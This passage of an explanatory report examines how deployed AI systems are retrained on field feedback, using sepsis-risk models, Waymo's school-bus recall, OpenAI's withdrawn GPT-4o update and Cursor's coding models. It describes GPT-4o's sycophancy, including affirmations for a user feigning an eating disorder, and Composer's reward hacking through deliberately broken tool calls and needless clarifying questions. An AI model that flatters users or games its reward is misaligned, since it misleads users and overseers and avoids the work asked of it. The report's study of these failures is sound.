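A useful record would show, for each patient, what score the model gave, whether anyone saw it, and what they did next. Analysts can then estimate the original risk by reversing the formula: r = r′ / (1 − ae). If staff act on half of the alerts (a = 0.5) and treatment prevents three-quarters of deteriorations (e = 0.75), a recorded risk of 25% corresponds to an original risk of 40%. The estimate depends heavily on e. Assuming that treatment prevents only half of deteriorations gives 33%.

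Leaving treated patients out of the training data is simpler but introduces a different error. Staff decide whom to treat, and the flagged patients they don't treat are likely to be the ones who looked well. A model trained on those patients would again underestimate the danger.

The cleanest labels come from patients whose doctors never saw the prediction. *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions*, a study plan for a heart failure model, keeps the model's output from physicians, so the outcomes show how well the model predicts under existing care. The plan acknowledges that such a study cannot show how the model would perform once physicians start to respond to it.

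A hospital could continue to hide the alert for a small random group after the model goes into service. This would be hard to defend if doctors already knew that the alert saved lives, but easier while its benefit is uncertain, because comparing that group with the rest would also show whether the alert helps. Where withholding alerts is unacceptable, the developer can keep cases from before the model went into use and give them extra weight in retraining. The model did not influence these cases, but they become outdated and contain little information about new diseases or treatments.

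The modification protocol should describe whichever method the manufacturer chooses. The FDA asks manufacturers about errors in labels and whether those errors are linked to the device's own errors. Successful treatment causes a different problem. When an alert leads to treatment that changes the outcome, the label correctly records what happened to the patient but is a poor guide to what would have happened without the alert.

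### The European approach

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this problem for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. As adopted, the Act counted a medical device as high-risk if the EU's device rules required an independent body to assess its AI. The duties for such products were to take effect later than most of the Act's other provisions.

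Article 43 of the EU AI Act resembles the American change plan. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in that first assessment, so scheduled retraining of a locked model should not require a new assessment either if the provider planned it then.

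A manufacturer selling the same sepsis model in the US and the EU could probably use much of the same paperwork for both. The FDA's guidance covers test sets, acceptance criteria and comparisons with earlier versions in detail, while Articles 15 and 43 of the EU AI Act are much shorter and leave most of that to technical standards and the bodies that carry out assessments. The Act imposes a legal duty to address feedback loops, so a European assessor has firm grounds to ask what the model's next version will learn from patients the current one helped save.

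## Robotaxis: correcting a fleet through software updates

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Unlike a medical device maker, it doesn't need federal approval before changing its driving software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, can investigate afterwards and press for a recall. In autumn 2025, an update caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. Public records show when Waymo found and corrected the fault, and what followed.

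### From driving logs to a new release

Waymo uses three sets of models. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator produces virtual traffic, and the Critic judges the driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how they produce an update. The Critic searches the records of real trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates a better way of handling each event and adds it to the training data. It tests the improved Driver in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fault is gone. If Waymo's safety review finds no unreasonable risk, the company sends the new version to the cars.

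According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), riders and local residents also report problems, and software labels most of the data automatically. Engineers could not watch it all themselves. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to the regulator's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

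The Driver also trains inside the Simulator by reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure rewards or penalises its actions and adjusts its parameters to match. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation for this, so the surrounding traffic reacts to what the simulated car does. In a replayed recording, if the simulated car braked earlier than the real one did, the car behind would carry on as before and might drive into it. Waymo (2026) shows a simulation that starts from a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then continues with camera and lidar (laser-ranging) images that a model generates.

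Waymo's best models are too large to run in a car, so it trains smaller "student" models to imitate them and installs those instead. A student may lose some of the larger model's ability, so Waymo has to test it separately. On the road, a separate layer of software checks each path the student generates against physical limits and traffic laws.

In the process Waymo describes, the company trains its driving system, the Driver, on company computers and sends the result to the cars as a new release. Individual cars do not change their parameters on the road, although Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) calls the Driver "constantly learning". Waymo also updates its maps continuously, so a car can behave differently at a junction while its parameters stay the same.

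Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model, so they may share mistakes. If that model misreads the lights on one make of bus, the Driver may pass the bus and the Critic may find nothing wrong. Evidence from outside the company, such as video from the buses, is valuable because it could reveal such errors.

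### A fault that came with an update

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign when it stops for children, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed to notify the regulator, NHTSA, of a recall, explains why Waymo's cars sometimes did not wait.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software could misclassify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's stop arm was still out.

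The new predictions may have been more accurate overall. The problem came from combining them with an older feature that had not caused this behaviour before, so testing the predictions alone could easily have missed it. To find it before release, Waymo would have needed to simulate scenes in which a car waits beside a bus long enough to start moving again.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, close to students getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open its investigation on 17 October.

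In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix, a correction issued outside the normal schedule. After validating it, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus.

Waymo corrected the last car 56 days after the first known event. It took 38 days to decide to send a hotfix and 18 to validate and install it. Installation was relatively quick because Waymo owns all 3,067 affected vehicles and did not have to persuade owners to visit a garage. Faster detection and diagnosis would have saved far more time than faster downloads.

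### Violations after the hotfix

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions. All 519 of the Austin Independent School District's (Austin ISD) buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. At least seven of these are therefore missing from Waymo's count, perhaps because they had a different cause.

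On 20 November, the district's lawyers complained to Waymo in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of the 19 violations had come after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours school buses run, but Waymo did not agree.

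The letter concluded that the updates were not working as intended. The evidence for this was weak then, because Waymo was still installing the hotfix when the five violations happened, and the cars involved may have had the old software. Later violations are harder to explain that way. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports one on 1 December, when a bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

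| Period | Violations in Austin | Waymo cars with the hotfix |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | 14 | None before 5 November |
| 6 to 17 November 2025 | 5 | A growing share |
| 18 November 2025 to 12 January 2026 | 5 | All |

When Waymo announced the recall in early December, it said that the update had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). That may be true, since five violations in eight weeks is well below the average of 1.5 a week that the district reported in November. However, the numbers are small, and the schools closed for part of those eight weeks. A proper comparison would need the number of stopped buses the cars encountered in each period, which NHTSA asked Waymo for in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

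In early December, the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, told School Transportation News that there were two or three more violations afterwards.

Even if the two cars had approached the buses 200 times without a mistake, their failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week could pass 15 of them. Simulation can provide many more approaches, but they help only if the simulated buses, lights and traffic resemble the real ones. Waymo said in January that it was reviewing data it had collected with the district on light patterns and conditions, which suggests that its engineers were also examining how well the cars recognised a stopped bus.

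The violation on 12 January had yet another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

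The hotfix could not have prevented this, because it changed how the car weighed waiting against clearing the way, and here the car waited until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. The problem also would not appear in a simulation where remote assistants always answer correctly. Waymo could require a second person to confirm the answer, or stop the car from moving while its cameras detect an extended stop arm. Both would change the rules around the model without retraining it.

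On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix, so the problem continued after the recall. The hotfix did not necessarily make the cars worse, since the period after it was much longer than the period before.

The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Schools were closed for the summer during part of that period, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. But the period also includes the start of a new school year, so Waymo's later changes may have worked better than the first one. The regulator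 has not yet established what caused the violations after the recall.

### The same fault in every car

In the recall report, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected systems had the defect, whereas a faulty batch of brake parts might affect only some cars of a given model. Installing the August release in stages would have done little to limit the damage, because most of the fleet already had it before the first known event.

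A large fleet also encounters rare situations often. If a fault shows up once in a million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 83 years, while a fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter it twice a week.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those who received a citation in the first half of the school year did not receive a second. Waymo had received 24 citations by mid-January. The comparison is partly unfair, because a company with many cars meets far more buses than one driver does, and the district had issued more than 7,000 violations in total. But a driver can be more careful after one ticket, while Waymo's whole fleet will repeat the mistake until the company changes the software or restricts where the cars may go. The correction then applies to every car,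 including those that have never made the mistake.

Waymo recalled most of its fleet twice more in 2026. In May, it recalled 3,791 systems from two generations of its technology because they might drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026). In June, it recalled 3,871 because they might enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

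In November 2026, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets after two traffic incidents prompted California regulators to step in (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). A company can impose such a restriction much faster than it can retrain and test a model. A year earlier, Austin's schools had asked for a similar restriction to keep the cars off the road during bus hours.

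### Who approves an update

Waymo approves its own updates. According to the company, it applies twelve readiness criteria before releasing a safety-relevant change, and a steering committee and a Safety Board take part in the decision. These bodies can examine far more data than an outsider can, but they belong to a company that benefits from keeping its cars in service.

NHTSA's powers apply mainly after release. In December 2025, the agency asked Waymo for the software version, video and cause of each school-bus incident, and for any related changes planned for the next 120 days. A company that does not fully answer such a request faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

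The regulator can also press a company to declare a recall. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later, and the company filed it on 10 December. By then every affected car had had the hotfix for more than three weeks, so the recall repaired nothing. But it put Waymo's explanation and claimed remedy on the public record, where the regulator could check them against later incidents. The regulator began that check almost a year after the hotfix, by which time Waymo had probably replaced the software several times.

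UN Regulation 156, which applies in Japan, the European Union and elsewhere, requires an authority to assess how a manufacturer manages software updates before approving a vehicle. If an update affects already approved features, the manufacturer may need further approval before releasing it, as with a medical device. Such a review might not have caught the August fault, which appeared only when two features interacted beside a school bus, and it could have delayed the hotfix.

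## A ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Video can show that a driverless taxi wrongly passed a stopped school bus, but a chatbot's mistakes are often harder to establish because many of the questions people ask it have no agreed answer. Developers therefore rely partly on whether users like the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI added this kind of user feedback to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version did well in most of its tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

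OpenAI published its first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), three days later. Willison (2025) had criticised the first as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By the weekend, users were complaining of excessive and misplaced praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that recent updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

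Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This changed the model's answers without changing its parameters. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

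The model did worse things than flatter users. OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

OpenAI could roll back quickly because it runs the model itself and still had the old version. It had released the update just as quickly, completing the rollout before its two days of monitoring began. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A slower release would have exposed fewer of them to the update, although complaints might also have taken longer to accumulate.

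### What had changed in training

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. For each update, OpenAI trains a pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. Each answer gets a score that combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

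An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while signals based on approval score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval makes up a quarter of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.65 to about 0.53. If a second change raises that share to half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.60. Engineers who tested either change alone would have seen the honest answer score higher.

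This was ordinary retraining on field data, so a user who pressed thumbs-up did not change the model they were talking to.

### What the approvers knew

OpenAI approved the update after generally good results on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts and covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users but also included high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. They largely did not test how the model responded to well-meaning users with bad plans.

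The approvers also had results from an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of other users. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. People who tried the new version seemed to like it.

This result was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the new version partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings to help judge it. Good ratings showed that the training had worked as intended, but not whether approval was a good thing to train for. Testing with more users would have measured approval more precisely but would not have revealed the flattery.

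The third kind of evidence came from experienced staff who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the release process had no test for it and did not yet include the company's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance. The approvers therefore had to choose between favourable figures and a few people's unease. They launched the update because users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

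The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, says that an internal team warned that a planned update was sycophantic, and that management overrode the warning because engagement figures took priority. If this was the April update, the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests, though it may have come from outside the hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to figures about users than to objections from staff.

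### Why approval can reward flattery

A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at that moment. Even an accurate rating can be a poor guide to whether the answer was good for them. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may not learn for weeks whether the advice was sound, and few people go back to change a rating.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When prompts described harmful conduct, the models endorsed it 47% of the time, according to a Stanford summary (2026).

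An earlier version of the work, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had made the chatbot sycophantic for some participants and not for others. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A developer retraining on their ratings, which didn't include the views of the other person in the conflict, would have favoured the sycophantic version.

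*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared user ratings with accuracy for GPT-5.4-mini under different system prompts. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, it scored 81.9% with a prompt that told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement and 59.6% with no special prompt. But in two studies with 200 and 198 people, participants found the version told to prioritize accuracy less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the one with no special prompt. A release decision based on these ratings would have rejected the more accurate version.

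Disagreement lowered approval in this experiment, but participants did not rate the openly sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. This may be because the ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic.

### How training strengthens the preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version, the probability that the new model gives answer y to prompt x is proportional to

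π(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)),

where π is the old model's probability, r is the reward and β is how strongly training pursues it.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the old model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. The model then agrees about 40% of the time with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 2. If corrections score one point higher instead, the same training makes the model more truthful. The effect is small if the old model almost never agreed.

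Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreeing with a user's mistake. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which are programs trained to predict human preferences. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The average over all the prompts could therefore improve while the model became more sycophantic on about a third of them.

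They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since people who hold a misconception will tend to prefer answers that confirm it. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons collect this kind of rating.

### A trial with a live chatbot

Meta tried something similar with its own chatbot and published figures. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples to predict the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can add to messages. Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

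| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye more often, sometimes mid-conversation, because users tend to send hearts when a chat is ending. Love reactions rose by 28%, but they are so rare that this means about 280 more per million messages. The helpfulness score, which a model of expert annotators' judgements produces, fell by 16%.

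Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their trial is only indirect evidence about GPT-4o. But it shows that judging success only by the rise in reactions would have been misleading. The researchers recommend using predicted reactions as a release test only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### How much of the blame belongs to user feedback

Two papers from late 2026 make user preferences look less important as a cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

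This is good evidence that much sycophancy comes from earlier stages. It is weaker evidence about the April update, because those models learned from published data sets, while OpenAI used ratings from its own product. Earlier stages also do not easily explain why one version of GPT-4o was noticeably more sycophantic than the version before it, unless OpenAI had changed those stages too.

The second paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%. Much of this 8.6-percentage-point gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate, but for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims the gap was 23.4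 points. In another data set, with annotators from five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, meaning that those annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers.

The effect of user feedback therefore seems to depend on who gives it and what they ask about. A developer could give more weight to ratings of coding answers than to ratings of advice about quarrels, though users will still rate some wrong code highly.

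Memory may have contributed too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This change should help reduce advice that users later regret, but would do less to reduce flattery that they continue to enjoy.

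The second account sets out changes to the release process. OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the checks before release;
- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good;
- give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch;
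- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Newer models seem less sycophantic. OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 report by The Wall Street Journal. The article also cites two outside studies, one by researchers from City University of New York and King's College London, who found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and one by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

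TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that users still disagree about whether ChatGPT flatters them. In one of five informal tests by its journalist, ChatGPT partly agreed that social media had made people happier and "broadly" agreed with the opposite claim.

These results concern the models, and better training could have produced them without any change to the release process. The evidence about the process would be stronger if OpenAI documented versions that scored well with users but that it held back because testers objected, and explained what the testers had noticed.

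The company has since faced the same conflict between user approval and safety on a larger scale. It tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among users, but restored it for paying subscribers when users protested. It finally retired the model on 13 February 2026. The company officially cited declining use, but The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

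### Giving a vague objection some force

Human approval adds little if the approver sees only test results and none of the tests measures the fault. OpenAI's approvers had also heard from experienced testers that the model seemed wrong. But the company had no firm rule for how such an objection should affect the decision, and a feeling that something is "slightly off" is easy to dismiss when the test results look good.

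A more workable rule would let any tester's objection pause a release but not veto it, since people who know a model well may dislike almost any change to its style. During the pause, the testers would try to measure the problem. For sycophancy, they might write 200 prompts in which the user is plainly mistaken and run both versions on them. Suppose the new version wrongly agrees with the user on 40 prompts where the old one corrected the mistake, and the reverse happens on only ten. By McNemar's test, chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference. A few people could do this in days, and the approvers could then consider a measure of sycophancy alongside the A/B results.

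Sometimes the testers will not find a way to measure what bothers them. Someone must then have the authority to hold the release on the testers' judgement alone, as OpenAI now says it is willing to do.

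## A coding assistant updated every few hours

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a widely used code editor, described a process that can release almost as many versions of its coding model in a day. That is too fast for experienced testers to get to know each version, so Cursor uses automatic tests to decide whether to release it.

Cursor has trained two models on users' reactions in this way. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit. Composer is an agent that takes a request in plain language, then reads files, changes code and runs commands to carry it out.

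### How Tab's training uses accepted suggestions

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what they will do next. If the prediction is confident enough, the editor shows it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions distract people, so a good model must sometimes suggest nothing. Cursor used reinforcement learning to train Tab to do this, rather than adding a separate filter to hide suggestions people are unlikely to accept. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when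 p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

To find out how to change the weights, Cursor uses a formula called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for Tab's weights, s for the state of the programmer's code, and a for what Tab does, such as showing a particular suggestion or showing nothing. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ does a in state s. R is the reward, and J is the average reward. ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to increase a quantity fastest, and E is an average over the code users are working on and the actions this version of Tab takes.

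Suppose Tab shows a suggestion half the time in a certain situation, and a single number z controls this probability through an S-shaped curve. The gradient of the log-probability of showing with respect to z is then 0.5. If users accept 20 of 100 suggestions, the terms add up to 20 × 0.5 × 0.75 − 80 × 0.5 × 0.25 = −2.5, so training lowers z and Tab suggests less often. If they accept 30, the sum is +2.5, and Tab suggests more often.

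The formula holds only if the actions come from the version whose weights are about to change. After an update, the logged reactions are to the previous version's suggestions. A navy can train on the same sonar echo from a rock for years because the correct label doesn't depend on which network classified it, but the old Tab's logs contain no reactions to suggestions it never made. Developers can reweight old data to compensate, but the estimate gets noisier as the versions become more different. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can compute the next step. In September 2025, rolling out a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

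The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79, of which users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

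Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub originally built its rival tool, Copilot, to maximise the acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and it also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code.

### The five-hour cycle for Composer

Much of Composer's training takes place before anyone uses it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions with the same tools as the real product. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that simulating the programmer is much harder than simulating the computer. They therefore continue the training on real sessions:

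1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights and updates them.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests that look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it replaces the current version.

The whole process takes about five hours. Because users' reactions are noisy, each update needs a large batch of them, so one person's reaction has almost no effect.

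The tests include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. A typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and has a much shorter description than tasks in those tests. In one task, the model gets a terse complaint about a program that reports failure after succeeding, and has to find the cause in the code and server logs. These tasks seem closer to real work than most public tests, although Cursor's engineers may not write requests the way its customers do.

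Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5 on users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor measured these gains itself and gave no sample sizes, margins of error or starting levels. If 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise that to about 82%.

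With so many users, even a small gain may well be real, but it is harder to tell whether the code got better. Surviving edits and satisfied replies are the kind of reaction that Cursor turns into rewards. If Cursor trained on these same signals, the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings both to train GPT-4o and to judge it. Response time is more independent, but a model can also finish sooner by doing less.

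### Two faults in the reward

Composer did learn to do less, in two ways that raised its reward. Engineers call this reward hacking.

One fault involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so invalid calls never received a negative score. Suppose a completed task scores +1 and a failed one −1, and Composer completes a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so as attempts became less likely, invalid calls became more likely.

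Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that a deliberately broken call would avoid a negative reward. The reward arithmetic produces the same behaviour without any such insight. Cursor corrected the fault by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, so an attempt, at −0.6, would be the better choice.

The correction works less well in long sessions, where one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added another correction at the point of the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint there, such as a list of available tools, which lowers the probability that a teacher model gives to the wrong tool. Training then adjusts Composer's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, for that turn only.

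The other fault was that Composer asked needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lose points but a question could not. With the same invented scores, an edit that succeeds 40% of the time averages −0.2, while a question scores 0. Asking makes sense when a request is ambiguous, but this reward also favoured asking when a request was clear but difficult. A quirk in the reward function, which Jackson and colleagues do not explain, kept the incentive from ever reversing. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply.

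Staff noticed the decline in their monitoring data and changed the reward function, though Cursor has not published the new formula. In the example, a penalty of 0.3 per question would be enough to make the edit (−0.2) score higher than asking (−0.3). Asking would still score higher than an attempt with only a 20% chance of success.

Tab's reward deliberately has much the same structure. Showing nothing scores 0, so Tab shows no suggestion when one would probably fail. This suits a tool that interrupts people, but not an agent whose user has asked for work.

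Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also more likely to be caught, because people who need working code will object. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. Both faults arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. However, users complain only about problems they notice. They soon notice an agent that keeps asking questions, but they may accept code with a security hole and find out months later.

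### Learning in service or a short release cycle

Cursor calls its method "online" for Tab and "real-time" for Composer. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) presents Tab as an example of agents that never stop learning, unlike systems that developers freeze and retrain only after performance declines.

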